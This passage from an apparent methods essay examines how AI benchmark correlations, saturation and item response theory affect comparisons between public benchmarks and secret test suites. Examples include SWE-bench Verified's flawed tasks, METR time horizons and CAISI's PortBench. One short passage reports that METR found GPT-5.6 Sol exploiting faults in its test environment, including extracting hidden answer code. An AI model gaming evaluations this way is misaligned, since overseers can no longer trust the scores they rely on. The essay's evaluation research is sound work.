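The line relating coding scores to science scores may differ between developers. Among Google's models in Amin's data, one extra point on SWE-bench Verified went with 1.15 extra points on GPQA Diamond, compared with 0.23 among DeepSeek's, though each estimate comes from only about five models. When Amin predicted one developer's science scores from a line fitted to the other developers' models, the average error was 6.5 points for OpenAI and 12.4 for Anthropic. How much scores scatter within a frontier group therefore depends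 partly on which developers it includes.

The choice of reference group is even harder to defend. The College Board can use everyone who took the SAT in a given year, but AI models have no such population. If the correlation among frontier models is 0.46, correcting to a group with twice the spread raises it to 0.72, four times the spread to 0.90, and eight times to 0.97. An evaluator could therefore turn moderate agreement into near-perfect agreement just by adding a few old models to the reference group, without any new information about the frontier.

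The correction also magnifies chance variation. With ten models, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.46 runs from −0.24 to 0.84. Correcting both ends for a group with four times the spread widens the interval to −0.70 to 0.99. The College Board can make the correction because it has data on hundreds of thousands of students.

The formula is safer when used to predict the correlation in a narrow range of models from the correlation in a wide one. If two suites correlate at 0.90 across a wide range, an evaluator can calculate an expected correlation of 0.46 at the frontier and compare the observed value with it. This still assumes a straight-line relationship and constant scatter, but it avoids presenting an extrapolation as a finding about untested models.

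### How evaluators choose the models

The formula applies when an evaluator chooses models by their public scores alone. Choosing models this way lowers the correlation between public and secret scores, but on average it does not change the line that predicts secret scores from public ones, because it does not favour models above or below that line. An evaluator can therefore still check whether a model does worse on the secret suite than its public score predicts.

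Choosing models by their public scores also favours lucky ones, which tend to score lower on a new test. People can mistake this drop for contamination. Suppose the true success rates of a group of frontier models have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 70%. If a model scores 10 points above that average on a public benchmark of 500 tasks, its true success rate is about 8.6 points above average. If the benchmark has only 89 tasks, the true lead is about 5 points. About half of the measured lead would then vanish on any new suite of equal difficulty, even if the developer had not trained on the public tasks.

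Evaluators may also choose models by both scores at once, for example by taking the top ten on an index that averages many benchmarks. Models with similar averages can differ only by being stronger on one test and weaker on another, which pushes the correlation down. To see by how much, suppose that both suites have the same spread and a correlation of r. The sum of a model's two scores has a variance proportional to 1 + r, and the difference between them has a variance proportional to 1 − r. Selecting on the average shrinks the spread of the sum by some factor k but not that of the difference, so the correlation becomes

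r′ = [(1 + r)k² − (1 − r)] / [(1 + r)k² + (1 − r)].

If r is 0.90 and k is a quarter, the correlation falls to 0.09, compared with 0.46 for equally strict selection on the public score alone. If k is a fifth, it falls to −0.14. The usual range correction, applied to the actual spread of the public scores, raises 0.09 only to 0.25, far below the true 0.90. An evaluator should therefore publish the rule for choosing the models, and preferably fix it before seeing any secret scores.

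### What a large comparison of benchmarks found

The clearest evidence for range restriction among AI benchmarks comes from an older generation of models. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 40 benchmarks with results up to January 2024. It also introduced BenchBench, a software package for testing whether a new benchmark agrees with established ones. At the time, researchers often used a fixed threshold, such as a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8, to decide whether two benchmarks agreed.

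The main experiment compared groups of equal size, from 5 to 20 models, chosen either at random from the whole ranking or as neighbours in it, such as the third to the seventh. Kendall's coefficient was lower on average for neighbours, and the difference grew as the groups became smaller. Results vary more in smaller groups of either kind, but random groups keep roughly the same range of ability as they shrink, while the range narrows in groups of neighbours.

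The groups of neighbours came from all parts of the ranking, so the effect is not limited to the best models. Perlitz and colleagues also compared Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, with three other benchmarks on Arena's top 5, 10 and 15 models. Agreement changed with the size of the group, and benchmarks that agreed well over a wide range of models often agreed poorly on the few best. Across many pairs of benchmarks, correlations fell substantially as the groups moved closer to the top.

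The results were also unstable with few models. Kendall's coefficient varied between random groups of models with a standard deviation of up to about 0.25. For Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, so a researcher could have reported moderate or nearly perfect agreement between the two benchmarks depending on which models were included.

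Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range, and reporting agreement for several group sizes, such as 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. They also recommend comparing a new benchmark with the combined results of several established ones, since agreement can depend heavily on which single reference is chosen. AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, had a Kendall's coefficient of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. Together, their recommendations for choosing models, references and correlation measures cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

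Instead of a fixed threshold, Perlitz and colleagues propose judging a new benchmark by how well other benchmarks correlate with the same reference. The new benchmark agrees if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average. This partly allows for how closely matched the models are, provided that all the correlations come from similar sets of models. But the rule is lenient, since about 84% of benchmarks would pass if the correlations followed a normal distribution. A secret suite of 40 tasks could also fail just because its scores are noisier, since Perlitz and colleagues leave adjusting for reliability to future work.

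*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranks models by their play in dialogue games and compares the English ranking of five frontier models with four established benchmarks. Kendall's coefficient was 0.60 with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena); 0.40 with GPQA Diamond; 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions; and 0.00 with BrowseComp, which tests agents on web research. Five models are too few for firm conclusions, so the paper calls these values descriptive, but it says the decline is what one would expect if dialogue games measure something the other benchmarks miss.

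Five models form ten pairs, so each drop of 0.20 in the coefficient means one more pair is in the opposite order. The strongest and weakest agreement differ by only three pairs. If the models were ordered at random, 14 of the 120 possible orders would still give a coefficient of 0.60 or more. Much of the disagreement comes from one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which was third in the dialogue games and 91st on LMArena. With models this closely matched, the pattern could reflect different abilities, noise or the peculiarities of a single model.

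### When a wide range hides disagreement

Comparing models released years apart can overstate how well two tests agree. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so even tests that measure different abilities will rank a new model above an old one.

Suppose average scores on two suites rise by 15 points a year. Among models released in the same year, scores on each suite have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model's score on one suite is unrelated to its score on the other. The table shows the correlation between the two suites when an evaluator includes equal numbers of models from each year.

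| Years of releases included | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.92 |

After four years, the two suites appear to agree almost perfectly, even though a buyer could not use one to predict how this year's models will rank on the other. Adding more models from the same four years would make the estimate of 0.92 more precise but would not reveal this problem.

Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations, whose median is 0.73. Its page summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories, but its method note reverses the two numbers. Either way, the category makes little difference. Epoch AI takes the high agreement as support for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability.

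Some of that agreement could come from the wide range of release dates. Epoch AI gives the example of time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two models the same way. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

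Differences in model size can have the same effect within a shorter period. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The study examined whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same ability agree more than those that claim to measure different ones. It is newer than BenchBench and covers more benchmarks, but it did not repeat the comparison between neighbouring and random models.

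For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, benchmarks of the same capability often ranked models no more similarly than benchmarks of different capabilities did. Rankings on a knowledge benchmark, for example, correlated about as strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks as with those on other knowledge benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also tested this with individual questions by fitting item response models, which place models' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. A single ability score per model predicted answers on a knowledge and a reasoning benchmark almost as well as two separate scores.

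A small model does worse than a very large one at both knowledge and reasoning, so a set with this range of sizes would show high correlations whether or not the two abilities are hard to separate in language models. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant general ability may drive the results and suggest removing it statistically in future work. They split the models into those released before and after October 2024 and found similar patterns in both groups. This makes release dates a less likely explanation, but it does not show what the correlations would be among models of similar strength.

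Amin's data may contain the same effect within companies. The correlation between coding and science scores was 0.72 across all developers but above 0.87 within each developer that had at least four models. Amin takes the higher correlations as a sign that each company's training methods link the two abilities. A simpler explanation is that a company's successive models improve on both benchmarks, which would produce a high correlation even if the two abilities had nothing else in common.

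An evaluator can reduce the influence of time by comparing only models released within a few months of one another, or by subtracting the average score for each release date and correlating what remains. Both methods narrow the range of scores again, so noise makes up a larger share of the variance. If the remaining true differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected correlation for the 40-task suite is again 0.50, even if the suite and the benchmark agree perfectly. A low correlation after removing the trend is therefore no better evidence of disagreement than a low correlation among frontier models.

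### Which range suits which question

Testing models with a wide range of ability helps an evaluator check whether a new secret suite measures anything like what its owner claims. If the suite cannot separate models that everyone agrees are years apart, something is wrong with its tasks or its scoring. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the suite works, because almost any test of language models would pass it.

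A company that must choose between this year's three best models needs evidence from models at that level, so a correlation of 0.9 across all models since 2022 should not reassure it. With a small suite, the correlation among frontier models will also be too noisy to help. The company can learn more from the score gaps between the three models, with their standard errors.

A moderately wide range of public scores works best for checking suspected contamination, because the evaluator needs a line that predicts secret scores from public ones. With ten models and a scatter of 9.7 points around the line, the standard error of the slope is about 0.65 if public scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 0.16 if they have a standard deviation of 20 points. When the true slope is 1, a standard error of 0.65 is too large for the estimate to be useful. Very old or weak models could bend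 the line, so the evaluator should check that the prediction for the suspected model does not depend on them.

Evaluators can report the scatter around the line, in points, next to the correlation, whatever the range. In the first example, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.46 while the scatter stayed at 9.7 points. Chance error explains much of that scatter. If the two suites' errors are independent, their variances of 60 and 4.2 together produce a scatter of about 8 points. Subtracting variances leaves √(9.7² − 8²), or between 5 and 6 points, for real disagreement.

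The scatter is also uncertain when there are few models. With ten models, it would have to exceed about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. An observed scatter of 9.7 points is consistent both with suites that agree perfectly and with suites that differ by several points on a typical model.

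## What happens when the public benchmark reaches its ceiling

With 500 tasks, the public benchmark has so far been more precise than the secret suite. It loses that advantage when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks, because a task that every frontier model solves doesn't help rank them. A large benchmark near its ceiling may separate top models no better than a secret suite of 40 tasks.

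### How much one task reveals

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, explains why. In its one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, an AI model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

This is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The log-odds of success are θ − b, so a lead of 0.5 in ability is a lead of 0.5 in log-odds on every task, easy or hard.

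Fisher information measures how much an outcome reveals about θ. It is the squared slope of the probability curve divided by the variance of the outcome. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), and so is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, which gives

information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

A task provides the most information, 0.25 units, when the model solves it half the time. Information adds up over independent tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. If all tasks are equally difficult, 500 tasks solved at 95% provide 500 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 23.75 units, as much as 95 tasks solved at 50%. At 98%, they provide 9.8 units, as much as about 39 tasks solved at 50%.

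The table shows such a benchmark as models improve. The second column gives the gap between two models whose abilities differ by 0.5, one slightly above the average score and one slightly below it.

| Average score on 500 tasks | Gap for a 0.5 lead (points) | Standard error of a score (points) | Tasks at 50% with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.4 | 2.2 | 500 |
| 70% | 10.5 | 2.0 | 420 |
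| 90% | 4.5 | 1.3 | 180 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 1.0 | 95 |
| 98% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 39 |

As scores approach the ceiling, the gaps between them shrink faster than their error bars, even though the shorter error bars make the scores look more precise. Between 50% and 98%, the standard error in percentage points falls to about a quarter of its size and the gap to about a twelfth.

A benchmark near its ceiling provides the most information about differences between top models when its tasks are equally difficult. Suppose the top models always solve 450 of the 500 tasks and solve half of the other 50. Their average is 95%, but only those 50 tasks provide information. If they always solve 475 tasks and never solve the other 25, their average is also 95%, but no task provides information.

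A Rasch model can show how many tasks still challenge the best agents. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, fits a Rasch model to eleven agents' results on 250 tasks, with four attempts at each task. The model predicts that the strongest agent will fail more than half the time on 66 of the tasks (95% interval 48 to 78), because their estimated difficulty exceeds its estimated ability. The benchmark therefore still has room to separate better agents.

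The same loss of information occurs at the bottom of the scale. Forty tasks solved at 10% provide as much information as 14 solved at 50%. Scoring rules can push scores this low. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, warns that a rule requiring every check to pass can give near-zero scores even when an agent passes many checks. One legal benchmark in the collection has about 60 checks per task. An agent that passed each check 95% of the time, independently, would complete only about 5% of its tasks.

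### Disagreement without a difference in ability

Gaps in percentage points shrink near a ceiling, so two suites can appear to disagree even if they measure the same ability. If the average score is 95% on the public benchmark and 50% on the secret suite, a lead of 0.5 in ability produces a gap that is 10 points larger on the secret suite. Converting scores to log-odds removes this distortion if the tasks within each suite are equally difficult, but it does not recover the information lost near the ceiling.

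The loss also affects rankings. Two models whose abilities differ by 0.25 score about 6 points apart near the middle of the scale. If their chance errors are independent, a 500-task benchmark with an average score of 50% will put them in the wrong order about 2% of the time. At an average of 98%, the error rate rises to about 29%, which is also the rate for a 40-task secret suite with an average of 50%. The benchmark at 98% and the secret suite would then order the models differently in about 41% of comparisons, although both measure the same ability.

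Correlations fall for the same reason. Suppose frontier models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, or 5 points near the middle of the scale. If the suites agree perfectly, the expected correlation between ability estimates from the 40 secret tasks and the 500 public ones is 0.48 when the public average is 70% and 0.28 when it is 98%. At 98%, even an infinitely large secret suite would raise the correlation only to 0.53, because the public benchmark also limits the comparison.

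Two saturated suites can appear to agree even if they rank ability differently. If models average 98% on both 500 public and 40 secret tasks, the 90% interval for the difference between two models' gap on one suite and their gap on the other is roughly ±5 points. The suites would usually pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. On the log-odds scale, the same interval is about ±2.7, so one model's odds of success relative to the other's could be 15 times as high on one suite as on the other. The models' scores are close because the tasks are easy, so passing the test is little evidence that the suites rank ability the same way.

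### Faulty tasks lower the ceiling

A benchmark can reach its ceiling well below 100% if some tasks reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

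At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that named the function differently would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three problems, but the description covered only one of them. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

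If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model's score of 80.9% would then mean that it solved about 97% of the sound tasks. Under the equal-difficulty assumption, 500 tasks at 80.9% appear to provide as much information as 309 tasks at 50%, but 418 sound tasks at 97% would provide only as much as about 52 tasks at 50%. A reader who assumed a ceiling of 100% would therefore overestimate the benchmark's information about sixfold.

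Models can exceed the 83.6% ceiling, however. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not specify, and in its written reasoning the model linked that parameter to a later version of the software. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over up to 15 turns, and each model reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

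Anthropic later reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. To score that high, a model must pass more than 50 of the 82 flawed tasks, even if it solves every other task. It might pass them by remembering the original fixes or guessing the unstated requirements, and the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

Near such a ceiling, the flawed tasks can determine the ranking. If two models both solve 97% of the sound tasks, but one passes 40 flawed tasks and the other only 10, the first leads by 6 points on the public benchmark, though it would have no lead on a secret suite of sound tasks. An evaluator with a large enough secret suite would detect a real difference between the suites, but would be wrong to conclude that the public leader is the better programmer.

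Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its own systems, so its scores cover a slightly different set of tasks from OpenAI's.

Some IRT models allow for faulty tasks. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) studies a four-parameter version,

p = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here c is the chance of passing by guessing, and a is the task's discrimination, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. The last parameter, d, is the highest success rate any model can reach. If a task's tests reject 60% of correct solutions, d is 0.4. Results alone cannot show whether a task that every model fails is broken or merely hard, so OpenAI needed engineers to read the tasks and their tests.

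Ambiguous tasks can also lower a benchmark's ceiling. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, the top models' scores clustered only near 100% on mathematics benchmarks with exact scoring, but well below that on most writing benchmarks, as one would expect if writing tasks have several defensible answers and scorers disagree about which is best.

### An index of saturation

Most evaluators judge saturation by eye. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its chance error. For a benchmark with n tasks, top score s₁ and fifth-best score s₅, they calculate

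SE of the gap = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/n^α),

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE of the gap,

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top five models have equal scores, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to its error. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.01 up to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high.

The exponent α sets how much each extra task counts. With α = 1, every task counts fully, as in the usual standard error. The default is 0.5, which treats a benchmark with 500 tasks as if it had √500, or about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this default because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost always receive a low index.

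For example, a 500-task benchmark might have top scores of 95% and 93%. Under the default, the standard error of the gap is 7.1 points, R is 0.28 and the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. If every task counts fully, the standard error is 1.5 points, R is 1.33 and the index is 0.17, which counts as low.

Neither label describes the evidence well. The default treats 500 tasks as if they were 22, which would be appropriate only if the tasks were very strongly related. But even with α = 1, the 2-point gap is smaller than the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance. Five equally good models with independent errors would typically show a gap of about 2.5 points between the best and the worst, because comparing the highest and lowest of five noisy scores exaggerates the difference. Their index would usually be around 0.08. A "low" index therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark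 can distinguish between its top models.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, 14 of them very high. Raising α from 0.5 to 1, so that tasks count fully, left the benchmarks in a similar order (Spearman's correlation 0.92), but only 11 (18.3%) kept the same label. This change can only lower the index, so at most 29 benchmarks would be saturated, and probably far fewer. Evaluators can rely more on the ranking than on the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

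The index measures how close the top scores are to each other, not how close they are to the ceiling. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation research, makes the same point. Akhtar and colleagues call clustering below the ceiling "stagnation". If models cluster at 50%, the remedy is to add similar tasks, which provide as much information per task as possible at that level. If they cluster at 98%, each additional similar task provides less than a tenth as much, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

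Of the benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as n grows.

### Do private test sets stay useful for longer?

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. They advise benchmark designers not to rely on private test sets alone. This could be an important warning for owners of secret suites, but the comparison covers 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones.

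With only four private benchmarks among the 60, even the most extreme result in favour of private test sets would not have been statistically significant. In that result, none of the four private benchmarks would be saturated, and 29 of the 56 public ones would be. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways to distribute 29 saturated benchmarks among the 60, gives it a two-sided p-value of 0.11.

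Akhtar and colleagues also compared the index itself, which retains more detail than a yes-or-no label. But with groups of 56 and 4, the average index would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Their result is consistent with both no benefit from secrecy and a large benefit.

Secrecy could also prevent contamination without preventing saturation, because better models will eventually solve private tasks too. If every frontier model scores 98% on an uncontaminated private suite, the suite cannot help a buyer choose between them.

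### Secret suites have ceilings too

METR's time-horizon measurements show what happens when models outgrow a partly private suite. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs each model six times per task, and fits a logistic curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The method resembles the Rasch model but uses human working time instead of an estimated difficulty.

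In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The table shows some of the new estimates.

| Model | Time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 | 2.3 |

With the old suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, so the new tasks helped. But only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The other 26 have estimated times. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

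The total of 228 tasks makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because tasks near a model's 50% point dominate the interval, as the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out. Hundreds of short tasks that a model nearly always solves can rule out a short horizon, but ruling out a very long one requires long tasks that the model often fails.

As a rough calculation, if a model solves half of the 31 longest tasks, they provide 7.75 units of information, and its estimated ability has a standard error of 0.36. If doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, the 95% interval in task length extends by a factor of about 2.3 in each direction. Errors in the estimated human times and similarities between tasks would widen it further.

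Statistical settings also affect the results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less. The January estimates in the table predate this correction. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

Cheating also became an obstacle to measurement near the ceiling. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited faults in the test environment. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

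METR updated its suite in November 2026, so the 16-hour limit describes the earlier suite. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure.

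One of the open-ended tasks asked models to design AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful. This shows a weakness the models share, but a task on which every model scores zero cannot be used to rank them. An evaluator needs tasks that are neither too hard for every model nor too easy, and has to keep replacing them as models improve.

### What item response theory can repair

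IRT is most useful when models have attempted different tasks. An average score favours a model that skipped the hard tasks, whereas IRT accounts for task difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that a task's failure rate is a poor substitute for its difficulty because the rate also depends on how capable the models that attempted it were.

In a simulation, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that IRT recovered the true ranking better than simple averages when many results were missing and tasks differed greatly in difficulty. But the simulated data were generated from the same kind of IRT model used in the analysis. The paper presents the result as a comparison of estimation methods, not as proof that real benchmarks follow the model.

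When every model attempts every task equally often, one-parameter item response theory (IRT) ranks the models exactly as their average scores do, as *CWE-bench* acknowledges about its own results. In this case, IRT adds a scale that does not compress gaps near the ceiling and error bars that show how little information is left. It cannot separate models with the same results, and without further assumptions it assigns infinite ability to a model that solves every task.

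The two-parameter model can change the order because it gives more weight to tasks with high discrimination. As *Position* (2025) points out, two models with the same accuracy can then receive different ability scores. An evaluator who reports only these scores has chosen which successes matter most, and readers cannot inspect the tasks behind that choice when the suite is secret.

Small sets of models pose a more basic problem. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test takers than the human exams IRT was developed for. Models' abilities may also fall into clusters instead of a normal distribution. They simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using three IRT models, four estimation methods, and task parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks. The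 classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and the methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

The information formula suggests why. With one run each, ten models provide at most ten pass-or-fail results per task, or 2.5 units of information. The standard error of a task's difficulty is then at least 0.63, about three times the assumed spread of 0.2 in frontier models' abilities. These errors partly average out in a model's overall ability score, but judgements about individual tasks remain unreliable. Difficulty estimates are least precise near the ceiling, where nearly every model gets the same result.

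Adding weaker models to the fit can help, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* selects models across a wide range of ability. Agent suites benefit less, because weak models fail almost every task that is hard enough to challenge a frontier model. Including weaker models also requires assuming that tasks have the same relative difficulty for weak and strong models.

### One ability score or two

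Evaluators often use IRT to combine several benchmarks into one ability score per model, as CAISI does. This score is a reasonable summary if the benchmarks measure the same ability, but evaluators cannot use it to test whether a secret suite agrees with a public benchmark, because the calculation assumes that they agree.

Pooling public and secret results can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose other models' results have set the difficulty of all 500 public tasks at 0.15 and of all 40 secret tasks at 0. A new model solves 70% of the public tasks, which implies an ability of 1.0, and 50% of the secret tasks, which implies an ability of 0. Fitting one ability to all 540 results gives 0.92. The poor secret score hardly affects the pooled estimate because the public tasks provide more than ten times as much information.

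Residuals, the differences between observed and predicted results, can reveal the disagreement. An ability of 0.92 predicts a secret score of about 71%, or between 28 and 29 tasks, but the model solved 20, a shortfall of 21 points or about three standard errors. An evaluator who publishes a pooled score should also publish each model's residual on each suite. A better check estimates ability from the public tasks alone and uses it to predict the secret results, so the secret results cannot influence their own prediction.

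Fitting each suite separately avoids the assumption of a single ability. The evaluator gets two abilities per model, θ_S from the secret suite and θ_P from the public one, and tests the difference by dividing it by its standard error:

z = (θ_S − θ_P)/√(SE(θ_S)² + SE(θ_P)²).

In the example, the abilities are 0 and 1.0, their standard errors are 0.32 and 0.10, and z is −3.0.

The two scales need a common zero point, since adding the same number to every ability and difficulty in a Rasch model doesn't change its predictions. Exam researchers often solve this with shared questions. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), for example, used a common pre-test to connect students who took different exams. A secret suite and a public benchmark share no tasks, but the same models take both, so an evaluator can set the models' average ability to zero on each. Like the earlier comparisons,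 this one can detect only a model that differs from its peers. If the tasks on one suite discriminate more sharply between models, the ability estimates from that suite will be more spread out, and the evaluator should adjust for that before interpreting the differences.

Separate fits do not give a small suite more statistical power. If a model scores 50% on 40 secret tasks and 70% on 500 public tasks, the minimum detectable difference in ability is 0.93, equivalent to a fall in the secret score from 50% to 28%. If the public score is 98%, the minimum rises to 1.26, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 22%. These figures assume that the task difficulties are known, so the true minimum is larger when there are few models.

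A single pooled score can also hide differences between kinds of work. Krsteski and colleagues sorted 30 benchmarks into five groups and found that the best agents were improving fastest at programming and had the most trouble with office work. Their method also lets an evaluator estimate capability scores separately for one domain or occupation. But they describe tests of function calling, where agents must choose and use the right software tool, as largely saturated, so a separate score for that group would have large errors for the top models.

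Another approach is to test whether two abilities predict results better than one. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes an IRT model that gives each AI model several abilities and each task a weight for every ability. To choose among such IRT models, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, repeatedly fits them to 80% of the results and predicts the other 20%. An evaluator could use the same method to compare an IRT model that has a single ability with one that has separate abilities for the public benchmark and the secret suite.

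With few models and 40 secret tasks, however, adding a second ability to the statistical model might not improve predictions even if that ability exists, because the evaluator cannot estimate it precisely. Even if the one-ability model predicts equally well, the evaluator still needs the separate estimates and their intervals to judge how large a disagreement is consistent with the data.

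## A worked case: CAISI's secret PortBench against public benchmarks

CAISI pools public and secret benchmarks into one ability score per model, and in 2026 it published enough separate scores for outsiders to compare the two kinds. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, put the model about 8 months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old. The published scores show a lag, but they don't show that secrecy explains the extra six months. A reader could easily attribute the difference to unseen tasks because CAISI pointed out that its evaluation included non-public benchmarks.

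### The benchmarks and the scale

The May evaluation covered five domains with nine benchmarks, including the secret PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes, so a partly working tool earns partial credit. CAISI also built CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges in which an agent must find a hidden string. But it took the challenges from an Arizona State University platform and classifies the benchmark as public.

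To combine the results, CAISI fitted a one-parameter IRT model to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving any given task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, with 95% margins of error of 27 to 46 points. Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by 199 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high.

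CAISI weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. PortBench shares the software domain with SWE-bench Verified, so it carries at most a tenth of the total weight. ARC-AGI-2 carries at most a fifth. Most of the evidence behind the 8-month estimate is therefore public. CAISI does not give an interval for the estimate or explain how it used PortBench's partial scores in a statistical model designed for pass-or-fail results.

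### Where the lag appears

Opus 4.6 is one of the two models that DeepSeek V4 Pro matches on DeepSeek's own figures. The table compares them on CAISI's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Access | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 63% | 46% | 17 |
| PortBench | Secret | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 46% | 32% | 14 |
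| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 91% | 90% | 1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 95% | 96% | −1 |
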